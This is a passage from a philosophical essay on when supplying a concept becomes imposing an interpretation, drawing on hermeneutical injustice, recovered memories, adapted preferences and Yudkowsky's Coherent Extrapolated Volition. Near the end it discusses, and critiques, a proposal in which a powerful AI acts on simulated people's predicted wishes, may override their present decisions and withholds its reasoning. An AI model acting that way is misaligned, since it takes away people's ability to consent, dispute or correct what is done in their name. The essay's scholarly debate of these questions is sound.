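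Now suppose that before she hears the reports she thinks of a third hypothesis, "a practice that rests on his power", and gives it a probability of 0.1. She keeps the other two hypotheses in their old ratio of three to two, so their probabilities fall to 0.54 and 0.36. If there is such a practice, the probability of each report is 0.5, and that of all three together is 0.125.

| Hypothesis | At first | With the third hypothesis | Probability of all three reports | After the reports |
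|---|---|---|---|---|
| I misread him | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Bad luck | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| A practice that rests on his power | Not considered | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.93 |

To get the last figure, we multiply 0.1 by 0.125, which gives 0.0125. The other two hypotheses together give 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009. The new hypothesis therefore gets 0.0125 ÷ (0.0125 + 0.0009), or about 0.93.

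Her wishes may change along with her beliefs. If she thinks she misread him, she may want to become a better judge of people, and if she thinks it was bad luck, she may want to forget about it. If she is fairly sure that he does this because he can, she will probably want somebody to stop him. A procedure that gave her the three reports but not the third hypothesis would predict the wrong wish, even though the information it gave her was all true.

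### What the example depends on

The three reports may not be independent. In the extreme case, two of the colleagues are only repeating what the first one said, so the reports count as one. The probability of the new hypothesis then rises from 0.1 to about 0.36, and she should still think it less likely than not. In a milder case, the colleagues have been talking to each other, and each report makes the next one more likely whether or not the practice exists. Suppose that after the first report, each later one has a probability of 0.8 if the practice exists and 0.6 if it doesn't. The probability of the new hypothesis is then almost exactly 0.5. This is why it mattered that the women in Ithaca had kept such incidents to themselves.

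The initial 0.1 matters too. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down. In the example, the rule fixes the ratio between the two old hypotheses but doesn't determine the probability of the new one. If the woman had given the new hypothesis only 0.01, three independent reports would have raised it to about 0.56.

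The order of events also matters, because in consciousness-raising groups the testimony often came before the concept. If the woman has already taken the three reports into account, found that they changed nothing, and only then gives the new hypothesis 0.1, the rule leaves it at 0.1. To reach 0.93, she has to reconsider how well the new hypothesis explains what she has already heard. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) connects awareness growth with the philosopher Clark Glymour's problem of old evidence, the problem of how something we already know can support a theory we have only just thought of.

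Economists and philosophers also disagree about whether the old ratio should stay fixed. Drawing on his work with Steele, Stefánsson argues in the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University that the principle is "not generally fitting", and defends a more restricted one. One reason for doubt, given in *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), is that the mere existence of a new idea can be informative. If the woman hears that other people have a name for such conduct, she may infer that it is common and that she is a better judge of men than she thought. "I misread him" would then become less probable relative to "bad luck". This wouldn't affect the 0.93, because the reports fit those two hypotheses equally well.

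Other changes could affect it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory so that a discovery can rule out possibilities the person had taken seriously. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) argues that awareness growth has two stages, awareness revision and then belief extension, and that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second. This seems right for the example, because the woman has to work out how the new hypothesis relates to the old ones before she assigns any probabilities. She may well have misread his intentions *and* be right that he treats junior women this way because he can. If so, her hypotheses overlap, and she must restate them before she can give them probabilities that add up to 1.

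Schipper (2025) allows for a more drastic change. In this model a person has several sets of probabilities and a degree of confidence in each set, and she acts on the set she trusts most. A new idea can lead her to trust a different set most, so from outside she seems to have abandoned her old beliefs altogether. Schipper thinks the model may describe how people respond to ideas that transform their lives. It may also describe Sanford's sudden change of mind at MIT.

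These disputes about how to add a third hypothesis don't affect the main result, which is that conditionalization alone leaves the woman's two hypotheses at 0.6 and 0.4 after the reports.

But she need not be as stuck as the example suggests. By her own estimate, the chance of hearing three such reports was one in a thousand, so hearing them ought to make her wonder whether she has overlooked something. She could also have set aside some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of". Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect that they might one day acquire knowledge they can't now imagine. Sanford's question "What was it?" suggests that she had a similar expectation. She would not have known from this what treatment to ask for, but she had a reason to keep asking.

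The example also doesn't prove that the woman needs a new concept. She could have understood the sentence "He treats junior women this way because they can't stop him" all along, and perhaps it had never occurred to her. The formal models treat a hypothesis that never occurred to her the same way as one she couldn't have understood. So they show that facts may not be enough when someone hasn't considered the right hypothesis, but a missing concept is only sometimes the reason they haven't considered it.

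### What Yudkowsky's text implies

Yudkowsky doesn't say whether "knew more" includes new concepts, but the story of Fred the hunter-gatherer shows that he expected extrapolation as a whole to go much further. To say how someone should design an AI, Fred would need "more than knowledge of simple facts". Yudkowsky lists background disciplines, new skills, reflection on the possible futures of humanity, and perhaps greater intelligence, as well as the moral questions that Fred "doesn't know how to ask". Nobody can answer a question without the concepts in it, so an extrapolation that answers Fred's questions must give him new concepts at some point.

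Yudkowsky also acknowledges that a crash course for Fred would take years and that, depending on how it went, Fred might end up designing quite different AIs. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread". Someone with more to learn may end up with wishes that depend more on how she learned it.

Some extrapolations that need a new concept are much less ambitious. Yudkowsky calls a wish short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, and medium-distance if she would need extended education and argument first. Sanford's wish for help with postpartum depression was short-distance, since Doress-Worters needed only one conversation to explain the condition. A wish's distance doesn't depend only on whether the person has the concepts for it.

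Fred can even have relevant wishes without the concepts. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but Yudkowsky is confident that he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, presumably because he wants his family and his islands to go on existing. Similarly, a doctor who understood postpartum depression could have treated Sanford because she wanted to feel better, without teaching her anything about it. But she might then have gone on blaming herself, and only the concept could have given her the relief from self-blame that she also wanted.

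A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defines the target as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly. An AI might know many truths that involve concepts we lack, so "everything the AI knew" seems to include those concepts. But the entry's explanation of increased knowledge mentions only "declarative facts and expected outcomes". Its simplest example, which is the same kind of case as Fred's diamond, is about someone who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade.

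The clause about arguments is a better way to bring in new concepts. For example, nobody can consider the argument that won Diane Williams her case without the concept of discrimination. But the summary has no counterpart to "had grown up farther together", the clause that best fits Sanford's evening at MIT.

Arbital also gives an example in which the procedure openly supplies a concept. Someone has circular preferences about pizza toppings, preferring onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggested way to help him is to work out what he would ask for if he learned the concept of a preference reversal and was told that his preferences are circular. If his answer would vary greatly depending on how we explained the concept, the entry recommends falling back on a simpler method, such as letting him choose among all three toppings at once.

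We can partly answer Velleman by trying several explanations of a concept and seeing whether the person would reach much the same wish each time. A doctor's explanation and Doress-Worters's would probably both have led Sanford to want help. Ruth's case is less certain, since a union official and a personnel manager might explain sexual harassment quite differently, and what she wanted might depend on which explanation she heard.

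### Superson on deformed desires

Even with all the facts and concepts, some people may still want what seems bad for them. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), the philosopher Anita Superson argues that tests such as Brandt's fail to exclude "deformed" desires, which oppression has shaped. For example, a woman's slavish desire to serve her husband passes the test if she still has it when she is well informed and free of mental illness.

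Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife shows the problem. She wears the clothes her husband likes and entertains the guests he chooses, and she is proud of it, because she believes that serving her family is a woman's proper role. She might know the statistics on divorce and widows' poverty and have read a good deal of feminist writing. She could understand "servility" and still deny that it applies to her, much as Brock Turner's defenders understood "rape" but denied that it applied to him, so if she lacks anything, it is an interpretation rather than a fact or a concept.

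Superson therefore adds a condition, inspired by Kant, that it is irrational to adopt a deformed desire if one appreciates one's own equal worth. The wife has to accept that she is her husband's equal and see what follows from that, which takes more than having the concept of equal worth. The condition would probably exclude her desire to defer to him, but the test would then depend on a moral conclusion, though one most readers share, as well as on what she would want if she knew more. A procedure for supplying concepts can help her consider that conclusion but can't guarantee that she will accept it, and a procedure designed to make her accept it would no longer be a way of finding out what she wants.

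### Did the women of Andhra Pradesh need a new concept?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. She reported that they apparently felt no anger about this before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum concluded that the programme had challenged "entrenched preferences".

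Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that the women's preferences had not changed. They had always preferred clean water to dirty, but they had good reason to think nothing would improve, so they saw no point in getting upset. They needed only information about the available options. Baber compares them to the fox in the fable, who calls the grapes sour while they are out of reach and jumps for them as soon as he can get them.

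Baber is surely right about clean water. As the article points out, it is hard to imagine the women saying they enjoyed their malnutrition. But clean water is an easy case, because nobody needs a new concept to want it.

A better test is Nussbaum's account of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. Nussbaum thought Jayamma seemed to lack "the concept of herself as a person with rights that could be violated". Baber calls this highly speculative, because Nussbaum reports no discussion with Jayamma about rights. Jayamma would have taken a better job if anyone had offered her one, and she may have kept silent only because she expected complaints to fail. That expectation is also a plausible explanation for much of the silence in Ithaca.

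But the concept of a right might give Jayamma desires that information about options would not. If she learns that another kiln pays women more, she can want to work there. She can want her present employer to pay her what he *owes* her only if she thinks of equal pay as something owed. She may have thought so all along, and nothing Baber quotes from Nussbaum shows whether she did.

Baber also uses "information" very broadly. On Baber's definition, a preference is partly what a person would choose given all relevant information, so someone who has never heard of Sanskrit can prefer studying it to studying Spanish. She can prefer something even if "the very idea" of it has never occurred to her. If the information can include new ideas, almost any wish that a woman forms after a consciousness-raising programme can count as one she had all along.

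The definition does allow for some changes in preference. Baber thinks that the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery changed theirs, because they passed up a chance to escape and one of them later said that her values had changed. But this test would be hard to use on Jayamma, because if she began to demand equal pay, Nussbaum could say that she had acquired a new preference and Baber could say that she had discovered one she already had.

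Baber's discussion of wife-beating comes closest to Nussbaum's position. In surveys, the share of women who said a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44 to 21 per cent in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39 to 10 per cent in Benin over a similar period. Baber suggests many of those who said yes were reporting what the local code allowed. Unless women know that other codes exist, they may not distinguish what their own code permits from what is right. Better-off and better-educated women, who are more likely to know of other codes, are also less likely to accept wife-beating.

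The surveys can't confirm this explanation, because education and money also make it easier to disagree with one's neighbours and to say so to an interviewer. But if Baber is right, some of these women had to learn a distinction before they could understand the question. They may well have learned it by finding out that people elsewhere live by other rules, but they would then have gained a new concept as well as a new fact.

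## When does supplying a concept become imposing an interpretation?

Someone supplies a concept by making it available to a person's own judgement, and imposes an interpretation by deciding for that person that a concept applies. When Wendy Sanford told her obstetrician that she kept crying, he told her not to want too much. He imposed an interpretation, and he needed no new concept to do it. Paula Doress-Worters supplied a concept. As Sanford recalled it, Doress-Worters described her own illness, named it when Sanford asked, and left Sanford to work out whether she had it too.

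We can also put the difference in terms of probability. In the earlier example, a woman whose boss had upset her came to consider a third hypothesis, "a practice that rests on his power". Anyone who suggested this hypothesis was supplying a concept, but telling her it was certain would have been imposing an interpretation, even if it was true.

A helper can also steer someone to a verdict without stating it, by choosing the concept she will use to reach it. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, discusses people who try to improve how others reason by shaping their concepts without consulting them, instead of openly persuading, informing or educating them. Suppose a well-meaning manager wants to spare his staff distress, so he teaches them that "sexual harassment" means demanding sex. Ruth, the insurance clerk whose colleague keeps touching her, will then conclude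 for herself that the colleague hasn't harassed her. The manager has largely decided her case without ever mentioning it. So we need better signs of imposition than whether anyone stated the verdict.

### Recognition and recovered memories

The most natural test of whether a concept fits is whether the person recognizes her own experience in it, though suggestion can also produce that recognition. Sanford recognized hers, and her relief seems to confirm that the concept fitted.

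In the 1980s and early 1990s some therapists, mostly in North America, believed that many of their clients had been sexually abused as children and had repressed the memory. They treated depression, eating disorders and poor sleep as signs of forgotten abuse, and used hypnosis, guided imagining and dream interpretation to bring the memories back. Ellen Bass and Laura Davis's self-help book *The Courage to Heal* (1988) told readers that if they thought they had been abused and their lives showed the symptoms, they had been. Many clients came to see themselves as survivors. Some of them later decided that the abuse had never happened, and several sued their therapists.

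Psychologists could not ethically try to create memories of abuse, so they tried milder events. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of four events from their childhoods and told them that relatives had supplied all four. The researchers had made up one of them, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. Seven participants (29 per cent) said that they remembered this event fully or partly, and six still said so in later interviews. Participants remembered 68 per cent of the true events. In 2017 Alan Scoboria and colleagues applied a common standard to the transcripts of eight such studies, with 423 participants. They judged that 30 per cent had formed a false memory and that another 23 per cent had accepted the invented event to some degree.

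Getting lost is a common childhood experience, so these figures may not carry over to abuse. Kathy Pezdek and colleagues found in 1997 that 3 of 20 people accepted a false memory of being lost, but none accepted one of having an enema. On the other hand, the experiments used a few short interviews, while a therapist might see a client every week for years.

Evidence about real memories of abuse supports the same conclusion. In 2007 Elke Geraerts and colleagues looked for corroboration of such memories, such as a confession or another victim of the same person. They found it for 45 per cent of people who had always remembered the abuse and 37 per cent of those who had unexpectedly remembered it outside therapy, but for none of those who had recovered the memory in therapy. This last group had only 16 people, and a memory without corroboration may still be true. But these results suggest that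 some forgotten abuse is real, and that a memory is less reliable if it came back while a therapist was looking for it.

The women in Ithaca were in a better position than these clients because they had always remembered the incidents. The speak-out gave them only an interpretation of those incidents. Suggestion can still affect an interpretation, as the false self-diagnoses after the ADHD workshop showed. Recognition is therefore some evidence that a concept fits, but weaker evidence if somebody has told the person what to look for.

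### Was she free to reject it?

Some recovered-memory therapists treated a client's doubts as denial, and so as another symptom, which left her no way to reject the interpretation. Kathie Sarachild's list of the ways women resist consciousness could have had the same effect in a consciousness-raising group. Doress-Worters, by contrast, could have heard Sanford say "I don't think that's what I have" without concluding anything about Sanford's character.

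Freedom to disagree is not enough if the disagreement makes no difference. In *Conceptual Domination*, Shields describes a manager who holds regular meetings to hear what employees think, listens carefully, and then ignores everything they say. The meetings only help him answer the charge that he runs the place like an autocrat.

Shields uses "conceptual domination" more narrowly than "imposing". Conceptual dominators exploit institutions, or the authority institutions give them, to make others adopt a view of a concept. They do so because the view serves their interests, not because they have tried to find the best one. One example is the Bush administration's legal memo of August 2002, under which physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The legal scholar David Luban told Congress that the memos left out the most relevant precedent,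 which a lawyer could have found in seconds. In that case, law enforcement officials were convicted for using water torture on prisoners.

Another example is closer to that of the well-meaning manager, but without the good intentions. A 2017 bill in Congress proposed to ban pyramid schemes, in which people make money mainly by recruiting others. Lobbyists for companies that critics accused of running such schemes had helped draft it. The bill defined a pyramid scheme so that a company could escape the ban even if it sold only to its own salespeople.

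On Shields's account, people who are sincerely but badly mistaken about a concept are not dominators. To distinguish them from dominators, Shields recommends looking at how well they reason, whether they expose their view to people entitled to a say, and whether they use their position to end the argument. Their own assurances are not enough, because people can be wrong about their motives. The account therefore doesn't cover a therapist who sincerely believes that her client was abused and won't consider that she might be wrong. She is imposing an interpretation but not dominating in Shields's sense, and her sincerity may not make the client any better off.

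In a single conversation, too, someone's freedom to reject a concept can be a poor test of whether it is being imposed. The philosopher Paul-Mikhail Podosky, whom Shields discusses, gives the example of a man who imposes his view of what "sexual harassment" means on a woman. She may be free to contradict him and still give way, because she has learned to trust men's judgement above her own. If he keeps relying on his authority after somebody points this out, he probably isn't interested in whether he is right.

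### Rivals, predictions and time

A person can judge a concept better if she also knows its rivals. Sanford already had one, since she had been blaming her crying on her own inadequacy. But knowing the rivals is not a safeguard if the adviser chose them all. A therapist who asks whether the abuser was more likely to be a father or an uncle offers a choice, but both answers assume that there was abuse. Having many rivals can also make a concept harder to judge. Clare, whose wife Sarah throws things at her, has plenty of other explanations, such as Sarah's bad day at work, and these prevent her from seeing the violence for what it is.

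It also helps if the concept predicts something she can check. If Ruth's colleague touches her because he can, he should be more careful with women who have power over *him*, and she can watch whether he is. But a prediction may come true for other reasons. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who were abused as children sleep badly, as do 50 per cent of everyone else. If the probability that a client was abused is 0.1, learning that she sleeps badly raises it only to about 0.12. Five such symptoms, if independent, would raise it to about 0.22. (The figures are invented, and real symptoms tend to occur together, so five would raise it even less.) Yet a client who ticks everything on a long list of such symptoms may feel that the concept has passed a demanding test.

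The last test is whether she still holds her verdict after the group or adviser has gone. This has some value, since a woman who agreed only to please the others can change her mind at home. But a false belief can last for decades, especially if she has quarrelled with her family over it and would find it painful to admit a mistake. A true belief may also be lost within a week. If Clare told a shelter worker that Sarah was abusing her and then went back to Sarah, she might soon blame herself again.

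A better version of this test is whether she still accepts the verdict once she knows how she might have reached it by mistake. In 2021 Aileen Oeberst and colleagues led people to form false memories of childhood, then explained that such memories can come from photographs, family stories or repeated questioning. Most participants then gave up the false memories and largely kept the true ones. A similar warning had reduced the false self-diagnoses of ADHD. An adviser can easily give such a warning, and one who refuses is probably more interested in the verdict than in whether it is correct. The test can still fail, because a person who already distrusts her own judgement may use the warning to dismiss something true.

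None of these tests defines imposition, but a helper who meets several of them has probably left the person room to judge.

### Children who need the concept from outside

The women in Ithaca could build a concept by comparing their experiences, but abused children rarely can. *Hermeneutical Injustice and Child Victims of Abuse* (Lo 2022) argues that adults control most of what children learn, and that parents in Britain and the United States can keep them out of sex education. Victims are also ashamed, and in a British survey about 75 per cent of people abused as children told nobody at the time. *Myths, Marginalisation, and Hermeneutical Injustice* (Lo 2023) adds that children mostly know only other local children, so victims have little chance of finding one another.

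Without the concept of sexual abuse, some children who have been abused tell doctors that they have a "tummy ache". One child, touched by a parent in bed, said the parent did it "because he loves me so much". For children to have a better concept, adults will have to supply it.

Lo supports this with a 2011 study from Hong Kong, in which Yuk-Chung Chan and colleagues asked 87 primary school pupils which of five short stories described abuse. 85.1 per cent called it abuse when a father slapped his son out of annoyance, and 65.5 per cent did when a mother caned her son for not doing his homework. Only 31 per cent recognized sexual abuse and neglect, although in the story about neglect two small girls spent two days at home alone with nothing to eat.

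The pupils who missed the neglect probably lacked an adequate concept, but the answers about the caning are harder to interpret. One eleven-year-old said that the mother beat her son because she cared about him and he had ignored her. Lo attributes such answers to a myth that children can deserve to be beaten, but the child may have understood the concept and disagreed about the case, as many adults do. The British law that Lo quotes refers to "unnecessary suffering", and a parent who believes in caning will say the suffering was necessary. Lo also notes that many American states still allow corporal punishment in schools. A teacher who tells pupils that all caning is abuse is therefore teaching them one side of a moral argument along with the concept. That side may well be right, but the teacher should not present it as a definition.

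In *Children and Marginalization*, a reply to Lo's first article, Bartlett (2022) warns that adults who impose their concepts on children may commit a further hermeneutical injustice. He denies that professionals have all the relevant concepts. Official definitions have to serve lawyers and doctors, so they tend to leave out the fear, shame and betrayal that matter most to the victim. If a girl says her father loves her, and a social worker corrects her because love doesn't appear in the definition of abuse, the social worker has missed something, because the girl's feelings for her father may explain why she kept silent and what she is afraid of now.

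Lo largely accepts this, but replies that offering children concepts can't be an injustice in itself, or all education would be one. Whether it is unjust depends on how adults do it. They should know what their concept leaves out, take the child seriously as someone who knows things, and let her add to the concept.

One method Lo recommends is for adults to tell a child a story about mistreatment that she would enjoy anyway, such as Roald Dahl's *Matilda*, and then explain that the headmistress is an abuser and not just a nasty person. The adults impose an interpretation of the headmistress, which does no harm, but they say nothing about the child's own father. She can make the comparison herself if there is one to make.

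Sometimes this is too slow, because the child is in danger. But adults can act on an interpretation without making the child accept it. If a social worker takes a boy away from a violent home, he may go on believing that he deserved the beatings, and the social worker can leave that subject for later. The boy loses control over where he lives, at least for a time, but not over what he thinks of his father.

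Adults can also go wrong by supplying a child with the events as well as the concept. *The Strangeness of Knowledge-based Injustices against Children* takes its main example from a crèche in Christchurch, New Zealand, where the worker Peter Ellis was accused of sexual abuse. A jury convicted him in 1993, after parents and specialists had questioned many of the children, some of them repeatedly. In 2022, three years after his death, the country's Supreme Court quashed his remaining convictions, partly because the jury had not heard a fair account of the risk that this questioning had contaminated the children's evidence. The adults had presumably been trying to listen, but a worried adult can easily lead a child who needs help to describe what happened.

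### When she says it does not fit

Suppose the same man who touches Ruth rests his hand on the back of Joan, who sits at the next desk. Joan went to the union meeting and understood everything the speaker said about sexual harassment. She says his touch isn't harassment, because they have been friends for twenty years and she often puts a hand on his shoulder too.

Joan may be right. Sexual harassment has to be unwelcome, and Joan knows better than anyone whether she welcomes his hand on her back. But she doesn't have the same authority about what he would do if she stopped. He might cut her hours, and Ruth's experience could be better evidence of this than twenty years of friendship. So a person can have authority over whether one part of a concept fits but not another.

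Someone might answer that Joan suffers from false consciousness, an idea from the Marxist tradition that members of an oppressed group hold beliefs that help to keep them oppressed. A parallel claim is that patriarchy has deformed some women's desires, as Anita Superson argued about the Deferential Wife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* discusses whether these women can be autonomous, that is, direct their own lives.

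The charge of false consciousness is sometimes true, since people do defend arrangements that harm them. But it is dangerous, because whoever makes it can dismiss any denial as a further sign of false consciousness. A denial can support the claim that a concept fits only if women whom it fits are *more* likely to deny it than women whom it doesn't, which is hard to believe. Suppose that 60 per cent of women whom a concept fits will deny that it does, which is about the share Wilson and Miller found for rape, and that 95 per cent of women whom it doesn't fit will deny it too. If we start with even odds, a woman's denial should lower the probability that the concept fits her from 0.5 to about 0.39. Her denial is evidence against the claim that it fits, though weak evidence, because many women whom it does fit would also deny it.

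Even if her preference is defective in some way, we still have to decide what anyone may do about it. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, a paper on consent and on preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances, Enoch (2020) calls the question of whether the state should intervene in such cases "very tricky".

*Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013) objects that philosophers such as Superson and Natalie Stoljar cannot tell from outside whose desires are deformed. It describes six ways a choice can be related to a deformed desire, and the woman is directing her own life in only some of them. To tell which, we have to know how she reached her decision, in her own circumstances and over time, but Superson and Stoljar rely on generalizations.

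To see the difficulty, suppose three women give up their jobs when they marry, and all hand in the same letter of resignation. One has never considered doing anything else. Another used to think that wives should obey their husbands but no longer does, and is leaving because she dislikes the job. The third thinks the custom is unfair but knows that her parents-in-law will help with the children only if she follows it.

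This is a good objection to judging from a distance, but not to judging at all, since a close friend might know which of the three she was dealing with. The article favours accounts on which autonomy depends mainly on how a person decides, not what she decides. Such accounts have difficulty with someone who thinks carefully but in distorted terms. The Deferential Wife may have spent years reflecting on what a good wife owes her husband without ever asking what he owes her. Supplying a concept could improve how she decides without settling what she should decide.

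The philosopher Uma Narayan answers the charge differently, by arguing that many women have made no mistake. She discusses women of a Sufi community in Old Delhi who veil. Nobody physically forces them to, and they see quite well what is uncomfortable and restrictive about it, so they are neither prisoners nor dupes. But they care about their reputation and their elders' approval, and some of them value the modesty that the veil expresses. Narayan describes them as bargaining with patriarchy, a phrase that is also the title of an earlier article by Kandiyoti (1988).

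A visitor who explains to such a woman that veiling limits her freedom is telling her something she knows. She needs better options, such as a way to go out unveiled without losing her family's support, more than she needs a concept. Narayan's reply doesn't cover everybody, since some women presumably accept a custom without noticing how it limits them. But a visitor who can't tell whether a woman has noticed would do well to ask her before explaining.

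Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about aid work, tries to keep the idea of a harmful adapted preference without the contempt that often goes with it. On her account, we should suspect a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that did not allow her to flourish, and if she would probably not have formed it in better ones. She argues that aid workers who suspect a preference should then deliberate with the person, because they may have misdescribed what she wants and because she should have a say in any remedy.

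Suppose an aid worker notices that a woman always eats last and least, and suspects that she thinks she deserves less food. When they talk, the worker may learn that she would gladly eat more if there were enough, or that she goes without so that her husband will let their daughter stay at school. Or she may say that women simply need less food than men. The worker can then tell her that she is mistaken and see how she responds. These answers call for different kinds of help, and only the last gives much support to the original suspicion.

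Khader's method still requires somebody to define basic flourishing, and the aid worker usually controls the money. A woman who wants the food parcels may agree with whatever the worker seems to believe. As with the manager's meetings, the deliberation matters only if her answer could change what the worker does.

### The careful listener

In her 2007 book, Fricker describes the virtue of hermeneutical justice, her model of how to treat someone who is struggling to explain herself. A hearer with this virtue is alert to the possibility that the speaker lacks adequate shared concepts for what she is trying to say, rather than being confused or foolish. If he has time, he helps her find the words and pays attention to what she leaves out as well as what she says. He may also seek out others in her position and ask about their experiences. If he has no time, he keeps an open mind about whether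 to believe her.

Suppose Carmita Wood's claims investigator had had this virtue. When she said her reasons were personal, he might have asked what a normal day in the laboratory was like, or whether other women had left the department. He could have asked these questions without having the concept of sexual harassment and without suggesting an answer.

The virtue also has a risk that Fricker's examples don't bring out. A listener who expects a gap may fill it with whatever he already believes. The recovered-memory therapists listened for what their clients left out, and believed they were helping them find words for it. Reserving judgement, the other half of the virtue, guards against this. An investigator who asks "What was a normal day like?" can learn that the professor harassed Wood, that he underpaid her, or that she disliked the work, whereas one who asks "Did he touch you?" has already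 begun to favour the first explanation.

### Distance and "I still disagree"

Yudkowsky's rule for ordinary helpers would protect Joan. It depends on distance, which is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Short-distance wishes, like Sanford's for help with her depression, take little explaining, and medium-distance ones take a good deal. A long-distance wish would be "blankly incomprehensible" to the person, rather than outrageous or annoying. As the distance grows, she becomes less able to check whether the extrapolation is right.

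Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend, Fred, should not go beyond the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," the helper should go no further in his name, even if Fred is wrong. Yudkowsky holds this because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and much too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He allows exceptions, such as parents with their children.

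But Yudkowsky exempts CEV from this rule. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why a wish is dangerous but grants it anyway once Fred angrily tells it to be quiet. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him. A very powerful AI is more like a genie than a friend, so it needs different precautions.

The argument shows that something very powerful should not always obey, but not that it should do what an extrapolated Fred would want instead, because the genie could refuse to grant the wish. The two reasons for the rule still apply when the helper is a machine. An AI might extrapolate much better than a friend could, and it might not have inherited our love of interfering, but somebody would have to establish both first.

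Yudkowsky partly provides for this by treating "do" and "don't" differently. He supposes that our very distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of caring a great deal about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good one to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The more distant those selves are, the less force their positive instructions should have compared with their warnings. For Ruth, this would favour preserving the evidence she might need for a complaint over filing one in her name.

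This protection is weaker than the friend's rule, though. Yudkowsky says that a person's present decision carries some weight in her extrapolated volition, but may be overridden if her future self would predictably be horrified by it. He also reconsidered the rules on "do" and "don't" while he was still writing. He decided that they belonged to a later arrangement that people might choose to live under, and that the original design should include them only if they did not make it too hard to change.

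### Can a simulated self agree for her?

To find out what people would want, Yudkowsky imagines the AI using a detailed model of each person's mind. Ideally, the AI would approximate the opinion a person would hold if we inserted new knowledge into her mind, let her think for a year, or let her grow up for another fifty years. So the AI could use a model of Ruth to predict whether she would conclude that her colleague had harassed her if she were taught the concept of sexual harassment. If it predicted that she would, we would still need to know how much this should matter to the actual Ruth.

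The model's recognition could be good evidence that the concept fits, and in some ways better evidence than Ruth's own reaction, because the AI could repeat the experiment. It could give the model a rival concept first, or a warning about suggestion, or a made-up concept that fits nobody in particular. If the model recognized itself just as readily in the made-up concept, its recognition of harassment would be very weak evidence. Nobody could run these checks on Sanford, because she could hear about postpartum depression for the first time only once.

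This evidence depends on how accurate the model is. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict people without creating conscious copies of them, and worried that this restriction might introduce systematic biases. Bartlett's point about professionals applies here too. If the model has no fear, it may lack the concepts that a frightened person has, though the AI might still predict what she would say. The actual Ruth can object that something is missing only if somebody tells her the model's results.

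Agreement can also be permission, which a prediction can't replace. Even if I know for certain that you would lend me your car, I still ought to ask. Nor can a prediction replace making up one's mind. A neighbour, or an AI with a perfect model of Ruth, can predict what she believes, but only Ruth can avow it, in Moran's sense. Until Ruth has considered the matter, she has not concluded that her colleague harassed her, even if we know that she would.

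We do sometimes act on predicted agreement, and Yudkowsky compares what humanity needs to emergency first aid. A surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger because she can't ask him and nearly anyone would want the operation. But once he wakes up, he can refuse further treatment, and she can't reply that his simulated self has already consented.

People could not easily refuse in this way under CEV as Yudkowsky imagined it. He says that someone who disagrees with the CEV need not change her opinion to match it, because it has no moral authority. But he also guesses that the CEV would hurt people if it argued with them, or even showed them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies, and he wants one that "will shut up and help".

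Doress-Worters explained the concept to Sanford and left the rest to her. A silent CEV would do almost the reverse, giving the concept to a model of Sanford and acting on the model's conclusion. Because it would tell Sanford nothing, it would not impose an interpretation on her thoughts, but it would act on one that she had never heard and could not dispute.

Yudkowsky has a reason not to let present-day people veto everything. He asks us to imagine Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law protected Black people whatever the white people in each state thought, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. With a veto, they might have blocked the changes we are most glad of. At most, Yudkowsky allows that a "Last Judge" might approve or reject the predicted outcome, if the theory of safe AI turns out to require one, but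 that judge's agreement would not be Ruth's either.

The example of a white man in 1800 who objected to interracial marriage is a good reason to deny people a veto over how others may live. It is much less persuasive about a person's interpretation of her own experience. The man was trying to control other people's marriages. If Joan says that her friend's hand on her back is not harassment, she isn't deciding anything for Ruth, who can still complain about him.

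With short-distance wishes, an explanation would readily convince the person, so we can give her the explanation instead of relying on a simulation of her. Sanford, for example, needed one conversation. We are most tempted to accept a simulation's agreement with long-distance wishes, where no explanation would reach the actual person, but then she also cannot tell whether the simulation has got her wrong.

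## Which concepts should an extrapolation supply when they conflict?

Ruth heard only one account of what her colleague was doing at her union meeting, but in some disputes, rival groups each have a concept for the same people's situation and think the other's is harmful. A procedure for working out what those people would want has to supply them with one concept, both or neither, and the answer can depend on which of these it does.

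### "Sex work" and "prostitution as exploitation"

The activist Carol Leigh, who sold sex in San Francisco, coined the term "sex work" around the end of the 1970s. She had come across the phrase "sex use industry" at a feminist conference, and thought the trade should be named for what the women did rather than what men did to them. People who use her concept class selling sex as a job, though often a bad one. Other feminists, including Catharine MacKinnon, class prostitution as exploitation, because the buyer uses money to get sex from someone who doesn't want it and who usually has few other choices. They think calling it work makes an abuse sound respectable.

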